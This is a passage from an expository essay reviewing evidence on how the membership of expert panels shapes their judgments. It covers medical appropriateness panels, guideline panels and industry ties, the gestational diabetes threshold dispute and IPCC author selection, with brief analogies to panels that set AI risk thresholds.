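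The pattern extends to decisions about real patients. McDonnell, Meijler and colleagues (2000), in *Effect of Physician Specialty on Treatment Recommendation*, followed 3,628 people with coronary artery disease at ten Dutch heart centres, where a team recommended angioplasty, bypass surgery or treatment without either. Teams of cardiologists mainly recommended angioplasty, teams of surgeons mainly recommended bypass surgery, and combined teams divided their recommendations more evenly. The teams saw different kinds of patients, but the pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for recorded differences. Patients were not randomly assigned to teams, so unrecorded differences could still explain part of it.

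### An experiment with twenty groups

A research programme in England avoided several of these weaknesses by creating many groups and deliberately varying their membership. It drew general practitioners (GPs) at random from a national database, and mental health professionals from the lists of two professional bodies. Half of the groups contained only GPs, and half combined GPs with mental health professionals. Sixteen groups met and four worked by mail. The researchers also varied whether the groups that met received a literature review and whether they were to assume realistic or ideal resources.

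Carpenter and colleagues analysed the answers of all 346 participants, who each rated 64 cases. The cases covered four treatments (cognitive behavioural therapy, behavioural therapy, brief psychodynamic therapy and antidepressants) for chronic fatigue syndrome, irritable bowel syndrome or chronic back pain. Profession made the largest difference. For chronic fatigue syndrome, GPs initially rated cognitive behavioural therapy about 1.2 points lower than mental health professionals did, and behavioural therapy about 0.6 lower. They rated antidepressants and psychodynamic therapy about 0.3 higher. Age and sex had smaller effects, which the researchers consider unlikely to matter except at the margin.

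Discussion narrowed the spread of opinion but did not remove it. A member's second rating moved about 0.3 points towards the group's median for each point by which the first had differed from it. Apart from this shift towards the median, the mental health professionals became slightly more favourable than the GPs to cognitive behavioural therapy, which they had preferred from the start. They also became less favourable to psychodynamic therapy, while the GPs' average rating of it stayed the same.

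Even so, mixed groups did not differ significantly from GP-only groups in their overall ratings. GPs gave much the same ratings whoever else was in the group. The direction of the difference between professions also varied by treatment, so an average over all four treatments would hide much of the effect of adding mental health professionals. Changing the membership of an AI panel might similarly leave its average strictness unchanged while moving its thresholds for biology and cyberattacks in opposite directions.

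*An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement* (Hutchings, Raine and colleagues, 2005) analysed the 16 groups that met and found that mixing the professions did not produce more disagreement either. This is consistent with Carpenter and colleagues' model, in which individual ratings still had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points after accounting for profession and the other factors. With that much variation, two GPs could easily disagree more than the average GP and the average psychiatrist did. Combining equal numbers from two professions that differ by 1.2 points would raise the standard deviation only to about 1.9.

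For the groups that met, the researchers also compared ratings with published research on the treatments. The ratings agreed with the research in about half the cases. Agreement was more likely when the group had received a literature review, and also when it contained only GPs. Mixed membership did not bring ratings closer to the evidence in this experiment, although the usual argument for mixed panels is that their members correct one another's errors.

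Only 6.8 per cent of the people invited to the experiment's meetings took part, and 8.8 per cent of those invited by mail. The experiment drew on random samples of working clinicians, whereas most panels are made up of recognised experts. All three medical conditions have unclear causes, and Carpenter and colleagues warn that the findings may not apply where the biology is better understood. They also tested 18 possible interactions in each model without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the smaller effects may be due to chance.

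Hutchings and Raine (2006), in *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments*, reviewed such results and found 22 studies that compared members within groups and 30 that compared whole groups. Specialty was the only characteristic with a reasonably general effect, and differences between countries followed no clear pattern. The review identified only five direct comparisons of single-discipline and mixed panels, according to *Developing clinical practice guidelines*, a later paper on how to run guideline groups. Hutchings and Raine recommend mixed panels because they can take account of a wider range of opinions, which does not necessarily make them more accurate.

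### How closely similar panels agree

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, measured how much panels with the same mix of specialties differ. They set up three panels of nine to rate coronary revascularisation (angioplasty or bypass surgery) and three more to rate hysterectomy (removal of the womb), choosing members at random within each specialty from a list of nominees. Each pair of heart panels agreed on whether the procedure was inappropriate in 94 to 96 per cent of cases. For hysterectomy, agreement ranged from 70 to 88 per cent.

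These percentages make the method look more reliable than it is. If two panels each called a random 5 per cent of cases inappropriate, they would still agree on about 90 per cent of cases, because neither would pick most of them. Researchers therefore use the kappa statistic, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For inappropriate use, kappa was 0.52 for the heart panels and 0.51 for the hysterectomy panels, which is only moderate. The heart panels agreed much more closely on which cases made the procedure necessary, with a kappa of 0.83.

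When Shekelle and colleagues applied each panel's ratings to real patients, the proportion of procedures classed as inappropriate could be twice as high under one panel's ratings as under another's. In Leape and colleagues' carotid comparison, 31 per cent of actual operations were inappropriate by the mixed panel's ratings and 19 per cent by the surgeons', a ratio of about 1.6. The comparison between the studies is rough because the procedures are different, but a gap of that size could arise between two panels with the same mix of specialties.

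Similar panels rarely contradict each other outright, though. Washington and colleagues added a fourth panel, run entirely by mail, for each of the same two procedures. The mail panels agreed with the panels that had met about as well as those panels agreed with one another. No heart case was rated inappropriate by one method and appropriate or necessary by the other, and only three of 636 hysterectomy cases were rated inappropriate by one and appropriate by the other. Chassin compared coronary angiography panels from 1984 and 1988 and found a similar result. Based on the counts that Murphy and colleagues reproduce, 82 of 96 cases stayed in the same category, and the other 14 moved only to a neighbouring one. Some of those changes probably reflected advances in cardiology between the two panels.

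Individual panel members also rate fairly consistently. In *Panellist Consistency in the Assessment of Medical Appropriateness*, McDonnell, Meijler and colleagues (1996) found only a small degree of inconsistency in each member's scoring when a Dutch panel rated 1,126 heart cases twice. Disagreement between panels therefore seems to come mostly from members' different views, and much less from careless rating.

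Less structured tasks give less stable results. Murphy and colleagues describe two groups of 27 doctors from diverse specialties. Each group listed priorities in women's health and then voted on them. The lists were similar, but "healthy weight" came top in one group, with 22 per cent of the votes, and near the bottom in the other, with 5 per cent. In another study, two groups of stroke patients listed the situations in which a patient most needs to communicate, and only 52 per cent of the situations appeared on both lists. A group of clinicians matched the patients' lists on 37 per cent of situations. Deciding which AI dangers deserve a threshold at all is closer to these tasks than to rating a fixed list of cases.

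Researchers have also compared panels with the wider profession. Ayanian, Landrum and Normand (1998) asked 1,058 American doctors to rate coronary angiography after a heart attack in 20 common situations. The doctors' median rating was within one point of a nine-member expert panel's in 17 of them. *Concordance of physician ratings with the appropriate use criteria for coronary revascularization* (Chan, Brindis and colleagues, 2011) found that 85 cardiologists as a group put 84 per cent of 68 situations in the same category as an official panel. Individual cardiologists' agreement with the panel ranged from a kappa of 0.05, almost no better than chance, to 0.76. This supports Coulter and colleagues' view that RAND panels vary much less than doctors who decide alone.

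The findings above concern consistency, but panels can agree with one another and still be wrong. In a rare check on accuracy, *Assessing the Predictive Validity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method Criteria* (Shekelle, Chassin and Park, 1998) compared one panel's ratings of carotid endarterectomy with the results of randomised trials that reported afterwards. The trials refuted none of the ratings and confirmed those for 44 kinds of case, which covered almost 30 per cent of the operations performed in 1981.

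This is good evidence that a panel can anticipate what trials will find, but the study covers only one type of operation and leaves about 70 per cent of those operations unchecked. Trials may also have concentrated on patients for whom the answer was easier to predict. Because the study tested only one panel, it can't show whether an all-surgeon panel would have done better or worse.

### Bias or knowledge

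Murphy and colleagues suggest two reasons why specialists favour their own techniques. Specialists may know more than other doctors about the evidence on when a technique works, or they may have a limited view of the alternatives. Payment is another possible reason, and researchers have studied financial ties more directly in guideline panels.

The survey by Ayanian and colleagues distinguishes between doctors' specialty and whether they performed invasive procedures. In complicated cases, cardiologists as a whole rated angiography higher than primary care doctors did. In uncomplicated cases, cardiologists who performed invasive procedures gave higher ratings than both primary care doctors and other cardiologists. Training in cardiology alone can't explain why the two groups of cardiologists differed. Performing the procedures might have changed doctors' judgment, through income, habit or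 experience of good results. But doctors who already believed in invasive treatment may also have been more likely to take it up.

Ratings also varied by workplace. In uncomplicated cases, doctors at hospitals that offered angioplasty and bypass surgery were more favourable to angiography. Doctors employed by health maintenance organisations, insurers that generally receive a fixed payment per member and so gain nothing from extra procedures, were less favourable. Financial incentives could explain these differences. But doctors in New York were also less favourable and had no such obvious financial reason, so local custom may also play a part.

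The English experiment suggests that doctors can favor a treatment without being paid to use it. GPs there generally earn nothing extra for prescribing an antidepressant, yet they rated antidepressants higher than mental health professionals did. Carpenter and colleagues attribute the professions' differences to experience with the conditions. Using a treatment many times teaches a doctor what it does, but it can also mislead, because the doctor sees much less of what would have happened to those patients under another treatment.

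Hutchings and Raine also found that people who are subject to performance criteria judge those criteria more critically than others do. Interest and knowledge are again hard to separate, because these people have a reason to want weaker criteria but also know where the criteria fail in practice.

McClellan and Brook (1992), in *Appropriateness of Care*, asked eight doctors from a panel on carotid endarterectomy to estimate the chances of outcomes such as a stroke within a year, with and without the operation, for 45 kinds of case. The researchers used those estimates to calculate how appropriate the operation should be, and compared the results with the same doctors' separate overall ratings. The two rankings had a significant positive correlation for only two of the eight doctors. The correlations ranged from 0.45 down to −0.38, so at least one doctor tended to favour the operation where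 their own estimates gave it less support.

For common cases, the doctors' relative estimates agreed very well with observed stroke rates. The trouble arose partly with seriously ill patients, for whom the doctors expected bad outcomes with or without surgery, so the calculated benefit was small. Clinical details also affected the doctors' overall ratings much more consistently than they affected the estimates. The overall ratings therefore reflected something besides the estimated outcomes, possibly values, rules of thumb or knowledge that the doctors couldn't express as probabilities. Later trials supported a panel's overall ratings of this same operation, so it would be a mistake to dismiss whatever the calculation left out as prejudice.

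The case for mixed groups rests largely on logic, according to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, a review for the World Health Organization, because differing results don't show which panel is right. Researchers could learn more by comparing doctors' separate estimates by specialty. Surgeons' estimates of stroke rates should be closer to the observed rates than other doctors' if surgeons know more, and should err in favour of surgery if they are biased. McClellan and Brook collected such estimates, but from only eight doctors, too few to compare specialties reliably.

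## Clinical guideline panels and the thresholds for disease

Clinical guideline panels write advice for doctors, and some of them set the cutoff at which a person counts as having a disease. This makes their work more like setting an AI threshold than the work of the appropriateness panels, which mostly served research on how doctors use procedures. The evidence about guideline panels is weaker because researchers did not choose the members or give several panels the same task. They could only compare who sat on each panel with what it recommended.

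### From appointment to recommendation

A medical society or government agency usually sponsors a guideline, appoints the panel's chair and members, and decides which questions they will answer. In *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry*, Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues (2013) examined 15 panels that US organisations had run or supported. The panels averaged 21 members and ranged from five to 52. Specialists in the disease tend to make up most of a panel, and sponsors may add statisticians, general practitioners or patients.

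Often a separate research team finds and summarises the relevant studies. The panel's members then judge how reliable the evidence is, weigh the benefits of a test or treatment against its harms, and agree on a recommendation by discussion or vote. Many panels publish a draft for comment and then revise it.

Evidence seldom determines what a panel decides, especially when the panel must set a cut-off. The risk of a stroke rises gradually with blood pressure. Studies can show how steeply it rises, but the panel has to decide how much risk justifies a diagnosis. A panel on AI would face the same problem if the danger from a model rose gradually with its capability.

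### Financial ties and favourable recommendations

*Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) reviews 21 studies of whether people with conflicts of interest write more favourable recommendations about drugs and devices. Almost all the studies concerned financial conflicts, such as consulting fees or company funding. The review pools the results as relative risks, where 1.26 means that documents with conflicts were 26 per cent more likely to favour the product than documents without.

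| Type of document | Studies pooled | Documents | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 4 | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 4 | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 4 | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 4 | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four combined | 13 | 1,456 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

By this estimate, nine guidelines with conflicts of interest would contain about one additional favourable recommendation compared with nine without. But the confidence interval for guidelines includes 1, so those 86 documents are also compatible with no difference. Only the interval for the combined estimate excludes 1, and the researchers had not originally planned to combine the four document types.

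The estimate is more precise for votes by individual members of advisory committees, which advise regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on whether to approve a product. Over 17,816 votes, members with financial conflicts were 1.14 times as likely to vote in favour (interval 1.07 to 1.21). An earlier study of FDA committees by Lurie and colleagues, cited by Moynihan and colleagues, had found no significant correlation between conflicts and voting outcomes, but a difference this small is easy to miss in a smaller sample.

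A small effect of ties on individual votes could still matter to a panel that decides by majority. Suppose a member without ties has a 60 per cent chance of voting for approval and a member with ties has a 68 per cent chance. If nine members vote independently and none has ties, the panel will approve the product 73 per cent of the time. The figure rises to 79 per cent if three members have ties and 87 per cent if all nine do.

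This calculation assumes that the ties cause the difference, which the studies can't establish. Nejstgaard and colleagues judged that 15 of the 21 did not adequately address confounding, often because they compared documents about different drugs or different patients. Companies may build the most ties around their most promising drugs. In that case, committees with tied members would vote favourably more often even if every member judged each drug on its merits.

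One piece of evidence does suggest that ties matter. In 2008 the FDA tightened its rules on committee members' conflicts of interest, and the one pooled study that covered only later meetings found a weaker association than the other three. A weaker association would be expected if the rules had removed the members whose ties influenced them most, but this is only one comparison, and the committees after 2008 also considered different products.

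### Radiologists and mammography

The review found only one study of conflicts that weren't financial. *Author's specialty and conflicts of interest contribute to conflicting guidelines* (Norris, Burda and colleagues, 2012) compared 12 guidelines published between 2005 and 2011 on whether women aged 40 to 49 at average risk of breast cancer should have routine mammograms. Eight recommended routine screening, and five of those had a radiologist among their authors. None of the four that didn't recommend it had one.

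With so few guidelines, this pattern could be due to chance. Five guidelines picked at random from the 12 would all have recommended screening about 7 per cent of the time, as the five with a radiologist did. Norris and colleagues put the odds of recommending routine screening at 6.05 times as high when a radiologist took part, but the 95 per cent interval starts at 0.57 and has no upper limit. The contrast is clearer for primary care doctors, who made up 38 per cent of authors on guidelines that recommended routine screening and 90 per cent on those that did not (P = 0.01).

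These differences are consistent with the ratings of identical cases, where doctors usually favoured the procedures they performed. Professional interests are also hard to separate from financial ones here, since many radiologists earn part of their salary from screening. Guidelines were also more likely to favour routine screening when the lead author had published more on the diagnosis and treatment of breast disease. Such an author might be more attached to screening, or might know more about what it can detect. It is also possible that organisations that already supported screening invited radiologists and breast specialists to write their guidelines.

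### Panels that redefine a disease

A new definition of a disease can change how many people count as healthy. In the 1990s, expert committees lowered the cut-offs for four common conditions. *The creation of the health consumer*, an article on health regulation, reports that the changes increased potential US cases by 14 per cent for diabetes, 35 per cent for high blood pressure, 42 per cent for overweight and 86 per cent for high cholesterol.

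Moynihan and colleagues examined the most recent definitions of 14 common conditions, which 15 panels had set out in 16 publications. Ten of the publications widened the definition of a disease, one narrowed it, and five had an unclear effect. On the 14 panels that made disclosures, an average of 75 per cent of members had ties to drug or device companies, and those members typically had ties to seven companies each. Twelve of these panels had a chair or lead author with ties.

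In 2003, the panel on high blood pressure created a category, "prehypertension", for people whose blood pressure doctors had previously considered normal. Nine of the panel's 11 members had industry ties. Three companies that sold blood pressure drugs each had ties to eight members. But the panel also cited studies linking blood pressure in that range to later illness, which gave it a medical reason for the change.

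The study had no comparison group, and Moynihan and colleagues state that their data cannot support the inference that ties are associated with wider definitions. Their figures show little sign of such an association. The average share of members with ties was about 72 per cent in the eight widening publications with usable figures and about 73 per cent in the six others. (One panel counts in both groups because it redefined two conditions.) On the panel that narrowed its definition, for anaemia in kidney disease, 15 of the 17 members had ties, 13 of them to a company that sold an anaemia drug.

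A more serious problem is that the panels paid little attention to the harms of a wider definition. Six of the 15 mentioned possible harms, and none assessed them rigorously. Under the earlier rule for restricting an AI model, a panel that assumes a needless restriction does no harm should restrict the model at any probability of danger. Similarly, a medical panel that ignores the harm of needless diagnosis has no reason to stop lowering its cut-off. Specialists may tend to overlook this harm even when they take no money from companies, because they regularly see patients whose disease other doctors caught too late.

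Lower cut-offs can also be right. *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* notes that earlier diagnosis and treatment undoubtedly improve health in many cases. Judging a panel's cut-off requires knowing what happened to the people it newly defined as ill.

### Two panels and the same glucose study

Such evidence exists for gestational diabetes, which is high blood glucose that doctors first detect during pregnancy. It increases the risk of a very large baby, a caesarean delivery and other complications. In the usual international test, a woman fasts overnight, then drinks a solution containing 75 grams of glucose. A laboratory measures her blood glucose before the drink and again one and two hours later.

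The Hyperglycemia and Adverse Pregnancy Outcome (HAPO) study tested about 25,000 women in several countries. The researchers withheld the results from the women's doctors unless glucose was very high, so that treatment would not obscure the risks. Complications became more common as glucose rose, with no level at which the risk suddenly increased.

The International Association of Diabetes and Pregnancy Study Groups (IADPSG), an umbrella organisation for specialists, set out to turn these results into diagnostic criteria. More than 225 people from 40 countries discussed the results at a meeting in June 2008. A panel with representatives of the association's ten member organisations and other interested bodies then chose the cut-offs. *International Association of Diabetes and Pregnancy Study Groups Recommendations* (Metzger, Gabbe and colleagues, 2010) describes how the panel chose them.

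The panel took the average glucose level in HAPO as its baseline. It then looked for the glucose levels at which the odds of three outcomes reached a chosen multiple of the odds at the baseline, and it considered three multiples. The outcomes were a baby in the top tenth for birth weight, for body fat percentage or for a marker of insulin production.

| Multiple of the baseline odds | Fasting cut-off (mmol/l) | Women at or above the fasting cut-off | Women at or above any of the three cut-offs |
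|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.0 | about 12% | 25% |
| 1.75 | 5.1 | about 8% | 16.1% |
| 2.0 | 5.3 | about 4% | 8.8% |

The panel chose 1.75, and *Gestational Diabetes Mellitus*, a later review, reports that it did so after a vote. Its cut-offs for glucose were 5.1 mmol/l fasting, 10.0 after one hour and 8.5 after two hours, and a woman needed to reach only one of them to be diagnosed. By this definition, 17.8 per cent of the HAPO participants had gestational diabetes, counting the women whose glucose was so high that the researchers had alerted their doctors. The proportion ranged from 9.3 to 25.5 per cent across the HAPO centres, according to *Application of One-Step IADPSG Versus Two-Step Diagnostic Criteria for Gestational Diabetes*.

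The three cut-offs differ much more in how many women they label than in the risk they represent. If 10 per cent of women at the baseline had a very large baby, the risk at the three cut-offs would be about 14, 16 and 18 per cent. Metzger and colleagues explain that the panel rejected 2.0 because it would miss many women with nearly the same risk. But because risk rises gradually, the same is true of any cut-off, including 1.75. The argument supports a lower cut-off but does not establish how much lower, so the panel must also have judged how many diagnoses were too many.

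In March 2013, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked a different panel whether American doctors should adopt the IADPSG's new approach. Most American doctors used a two-step test. Women first drank 50 grams of glucose without fasting, and only those with a high reading went on to a three-hour test with 100 grams. This identified gestational diabetes in 5 to 6 per cent of pregnant women. The panel expected the new approach to raise the figure to between 15 and 20 per cent.

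In *NIH consensus development conference*, Vandorsten, Dodson and colleagues describe their 15-member panel as "nonadvocate". It included experts in obstetrics, paediatrics, diabetes research, biostatistics, health economics and decision analysis, as well as a patient representative, according to NIH's *Panel supports maintaining the current diagnostic approach for gestational diabetes mellitus*. Sixteen other experts presented evidence, and a Canadian university supplied a systematic review.

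The panel saw advantages in a single international standard and a one-visit diagnosis. But it recommended keeping the two steps, because it was unclear whether the additional women diagnosed would benefit from treatment. They would face more appointments, costs and anxiety, and there was evidence that the label itself could lead to more caesareans. The panel said it would change its conclusion if research resolved these concerns.

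McIntyre (2013), who chaired the IADPSG and had been a principal investigator on HAPO, attacked this reasoning in *Diagnosing Gestational Diabetes Mellitus*. He pointed out that about 30 per cent of American women aged 18 to 44 had diabetes or prediabetes, so it made little sense to limit the diagnosis in pregnancy to 5 or 6 per cent. He also argued that the existing criteria had a weaker basis than the new ones, because they came from 1956 and 1957 data on whether mothers later developed diabetes, not on what happened to their babies. Nobody had demanded the kind of proof for the existing criteria that the NIH panel wanted before changing them.

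McIntyre also observed that one widely used set of American cut-offs was very close to the IADPSG's. The American approach required two high readings, while the IADPSG required one. In HAPO, 16.1 per cent of women had at least one reading over the IADPSG's cut-offs, but only 5.0 per cent had two or more. Much of the gap in prevalence therefore seems to come from the number of high readings required, and much less from the cut-offs. An AI developer that runs several tests for a dangerous capability must also choose whether to act on one positive result or wait for two.

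### Why the two panels differed

Membership might explain the difference. The IADPSG's paper, by Metzger and colleagues, lists 15 authors, at least seven of whom also co-wrote HAPO's main results. People who had spent years on the study might want it to change practice, though they also knew its data better than anyone else. Company money is an unlikely explanation, since the paper disclosed research support for only one contributor.

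The NIH panel had specialists too, including several kinds of obstetric expert. Rollins reports in *NIH Panel Supports Status Quo for Gestational Diabetes Testing* that the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists had endorsed the two-step approach in 2011. The American Diabetes Association supported the IADPSG's criteria. The disagreement may therefore have been partly between obstetricians and diabetes specialists, not simply between specialists and outsiders.

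The panels also had different tasks. The IADPSG convened its conference to work out how to create criteria from HAPO and establish the 75-gram test as the international standard. Keeping the old American approach would have meant failing at that task. The NIH panel had to decide whether a change was justified, so "not yet" was an acceptable answer. If each panel had answered the other's question, their conclusions might have been closer, even with the same members.

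### What later trials found

Crowther, Samuel and colleagues (2022), in *Lower versus Higher Glycemic Criteria for Diagnosis of Gestational Diabetes*, randomly assigned 4,061 women in New Zealand to diagnosis by the IADPSG's lower cut-offs or by the country's higher ones (5.5 mmol/l fasting or 9.0 after two hours). Under the lower cut-offs, 15.3 per cent of women were diagnosed, compared with 6.1 per cent under the higher ones. The additional diagnoses made no detectable difference overall to the share of babies who were large for their gestational age, which was 8.8 per cent in the first group and 8.9 per cent in the second. Women in the first group had more induced labours and used more health services.

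This result appears to vindicate the NIH panel, but outcomes differed among the women whose readings fell between the two sets of cut-offs. The 195 who received treatment were about half as likely to have a large baby as the 178 who did not, according to *Australasian Diabetes in Pregnancy Society (ADIPS) 2025 consensus recommendations* (Sweeting, Hare and colleagues, 2025). They also had less pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy, but their babies were more likely to be unusually small.

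The two findings are compatible because the choice of cut-off changed the diagnosis of only about 9 per cent of women. Suppose that 18 per cent of those women would have a large baby without treatment and that treatment halves the risk. The rate among all women would then fall by only about 0.8 percentage points, but the researchers designed the trial to detect a fall of 2.9 points. The trial therefore gives some support both to the specialists' belief that treatment would help these women and to the NIH panel's concern about the burden. It can't settle the panel's exact question because it didn't test the American two-step approach.

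The Australasian specialist society largely endorsed the IADPSG's cut-offs in 2014. By 2023–24, almost one in five pregnant women in Australia had gestational diabetes, according to official health statistics in AIHW's *Gestational diabetes*. In 2025 the society raised its cut-offs to 5.3, 10.6 and 9.0 mmol/l, which correspond to the multiple of 2.0 that the IADPSG had rejected. AusDoc's *New gestational diabetes guidelines set higher glucose thresholds for diagnosis* describes the aim as reducing over-medicalisation of low-risk pregnancies.

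Sweeting and colleagues had new trials, but they also consulted patients, policymakers and a range of health professions, and considered 60 written submissions. A group of specialists can evidently raise its threshold, but it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the new evidence and how much from the wider consultation. Guideline bodies still use different thresholds. Britain's guideline institute, NICE, uses 5.6 mmol/l fasting and 7.8 after two hours, according to *Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Across the Perinatal Continuum*, while *Hyperglycaemia in pregnancy* lists German and Belgian guidelines that still use the IADPSG's numbers.

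### Conflicted experts and their defenders

The effect of financial ties is harder to assess than the gestational diabetes dispute, because companies probably seek advisers who already think well of their drugs. These doctors might have voted for the drugs without being paid. Comparing doctors' votes at a single point in time cannot show whether payment changed their views, but comparing what they wrote before and after their first payment would help.

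Defenders of experts with conflicts of interest also argue that industry work and expertise go together. Companies hire people who understand a disease, and those people learn about a drug by testing it. Excluding them could leave a panel with few senior specialists. Moynihan and colleagues studied a 2009 asthma panel on which 20 of the 24 members had ties to a single company. They accept that specialists without ties may be harder to find, and that the high proportion of panel members with ties may simply reflect the profession as a whole. The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, warned in 2009 against assuming that any particular professional will let money influence their judgment, but it still recommended that guideline panels generally exclude people with conflicts.

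Better knowledge doesn't easily explain why members with ties to drug companies vote more favourably on average. It should make them more critical of poor drugs as well as more confident about good ones. It would tilt their votes towards approval only if other members tended to underrate drugs, which is possible if doctors are too cautious about products they have never used. Comparing the votes with how the drugs later performed could test this. Nejstgaard and colleagues measured whether recommendations were favourable, not whether they were correct.

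The data are also thin. The eight guideline studies in their review covered a median of nine guidelines each, and two compared only a single pair. Undisclosed ties are another problem. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* examined 45 Danish guidelines and found that 53 per cent of their authors had conflicts, but only one guideline included a disclosure statement. Eleven of the 21 studies in the review relied solely on such disclosures. If those studies counted some authors with ties as independent, they probably understated the difference between the groups.

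Reviewers draw different practical conclusions from this evidence. Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines*, a public summary of the same review, advises doctors and patients to rely mainly on guidelines by authors without financial conflicts. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* also urges readers to check for conflicts, but describes their influence on recommendations as uncertain. A sponsor that can find equally knowledgeable people without ties loses little by appointing them, so the case for caution does not require proof that any particular member is biased. If the sponsor cannot find such people, it has to weigh a small and uncertain bias against an unmeasured loss of expertise.

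## IPCC author selection and the text that authors produce

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that governments have used as a model for expert panels on AI, assesses published research on climate change. Its authors mostly write, and seldom vote or give ratings. The composition of an author team would therefore mainly affect what the team includes, how it words a finding, and which objections it accepts. Researchers can trace some of these effects sentence by sentence, because the IPCC releases drafts, governments' comments on them, and its authors' names and employers.

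### Nomination and selection

An IPCC assessment takes up to seven years and produces three main reports, on the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and mitigation (reducing emissions). Governments approve each report's outline before the IPCC appoints any authors. Some have used that stage to oppose terms such as "fossil fuel", according to *Governmental Approval*, an account of how governments take part in the process.

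The IPCC then asks governments and observer organisations, which include universities, for nominations. Each government has a "focal point", often its environment ministry or weather service, which chooses which of the country's applicants to nominate. According to the IPCC's factsheet on author selection, the Bureau of the relevant working group, a committee of senior scientists elected by governments, makes the final choice. The Bureau selects people for their expertise, but it also seeks a mix of regions, scientific views, men and women, and newcomers and experienced authors. It can appoint people it knows only through their work. A government can therefore influence who is available, but it can't guarantee anyone a place.

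For the current Seventh Assessment, the Bureau chose more than 660 people from 3,771 nominees, according to the research network Earth System Governance. *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025) counts authors from 90 countries. Forty-two per cent worked at institutions in the global south, the highest share for any set of assessment reports, and 46 per cent were women. Nearly a third of all authors came from five countries: Britain (59), the United States (55), Australia (34), Germany (32) and China (29).

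These counts classify authors by the country where they work, which is often not their country of citizenship. Of the 59 authors at British institutions, 28 were citizens of other countries. Half of all authors were citizens of countries in the global south, while 42 per cent worked there. Thirteen authors worked in Saudi Arabia, including several at a petroleum research centre and one at the oil company Saudi Aramco, but only five were Saudi citizens.

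The American case shows how much the choice of authors can depend on who nominates them. In February 2025, the Trump administration pulled out of an IPCC meeting and ordered federal climate scientists to stop work on the assessment. Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work* describes how universities with observer status and the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, then organised nominations themselves. These nominations preserved most of the American places, with 55 authors compared with 74 in the previous assessment, but the number from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the main federal climate agency, fell from eight to one.

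People from industry may also become authors. The IPCC (2024) applies a conflict-of-interest policy to its leaders and to the authors responsible for a report's content. It asks them for information so that it can evaluate each case, and it does not automatically treat a potential conflict as a real one.

### What geographic breadth adds

The IPCC draws authors from many regions so that no country's perspective dominates. How well this works depends on whether people from different countries bring different knowledge and assumptions. *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (Corbera, Calvet-Mir and colleagues, 2016) examined the 273 people who wrote the Fifth Assessment's 2014 mitigation report. It traced where they had trained and who had written papers with whom.

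Economists and engineers made up 49 per cent of the authors whose training the researchers could identify, and 58 per cent of the coordinating lead authors, who run the chapters. American and British institutions had trained a dominant share of the team. Corbera and colleagues argue that this shared training limits what geographic breadth can add. A Brazilian and an Indian economist who both took doctorates in the United States may use the same kinds of model and read the same journals, so their errors could be highly correlated despite their different nationalities. Someone with other training might question an assumption that both economists share, such as that cost is the best basis for comparing climate policies.

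The argument is plausible, but the data show only who wrote the report, not whether other authors would have reached other conclusions. One would also expect a large share of economists and engineers if much of the research on mitigation comes from those fields. The 42 per cent figure for the Seventh Assessment doesn't settle the question either, because it doesn't measure where the authors studied.

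Coverage of Indigenous peoples shows a more direct link between authors and text. Of the 309 authors and review editors listed in 2011 for the Fifth Assessment's report on impacts, only nine had published research on Indigenous peoples and climate change in the previous decade. They worked on six of the 30 chapters. In the finished report, chapters with these researchers generally covered Indigenous peoples more fully. The chapters on polar regions and human security, with two of the nine each, had the most mentions, at 59 and 58.

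Subject matter must explain part of this pattern, since a chapter on the Arctic would have to discuss the Inuit whoever wrote it. The pattern also had clear exceptions. The Australasia chapter had none of the nine authors but 38 mentions, while the chapter on land and freshwater ecosystems had one of the nine and no mentions, so having a specialist on the team evidently doesn't guarantee coverage. Reviewers can't be relied on to fill the gap either. Only 115 of the 37,185 review comments on the previous impacts report concerned Indigenous peoples, although the authors accepted 85 per cent of those.

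### Government comments on the 2022 mitigation summary

The most detailed evidence that an IPCC team's composition affects its text comes from *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026). It examines whether IPCC authors are more likely to accept a government's comment when some of them work in that country.

Each main report has a Summary for Policymakers, a short version that governments approve line by line. Before the approval meeting, governments send written comments on a draft, and the authors decide how to respond. In *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, Bayer and Crippa (2025) attribute governments' attempts to influence the text to their national interests. For the 2022 mitigation report, governments sent 4,954 comments on a summary of about 40 pages. Bayer and Crippa excluded comments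 from the European Union, purely editorial comments, and comments that raised several points or concerned several passages, which left 3,646.

Two research assistants compared the draft with the revised text. They counted a comment as accepted if the authors had changed the text in any way to address it, even if the wording differed from the government's proposal. They separately recorded whether the authors had deleted anything. The assistants agreed on acceptance for 86 per cent of comments and on deletion for 94 per cent.

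The researchers then had to work out who was responsible for each passage. Every paragraph and figure in the summary cites the chapters of the full report it is based on, so they assigned each comment to those chapters' authors. Commenting on one figure, the United States asked why solar panels supplied only half as much of the world's electricity as onshore wind when their capacity was about the same. The figure was based on two chapters with 12 authors each, and three of the 24 worked at American universities, so the comment had a home-country academic share of 12.5 per cent. The authors accepted the comment and added an explanation to the caption.

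The authors accepted 31 per cent of comments overall. The rate was 37 per cent for the United States and Germany, which had many authors, and 43 per cent for Australia. But these rates alone are weak evidence that having more authors gets a country's comments accepted. Belgium and St Lucia had high acceptance rates with few authors or none. A rich country can also afford both more climate researchers and more officials to write careful comments, and English-speaking governments may find it easier to propose wording that the authors can use.

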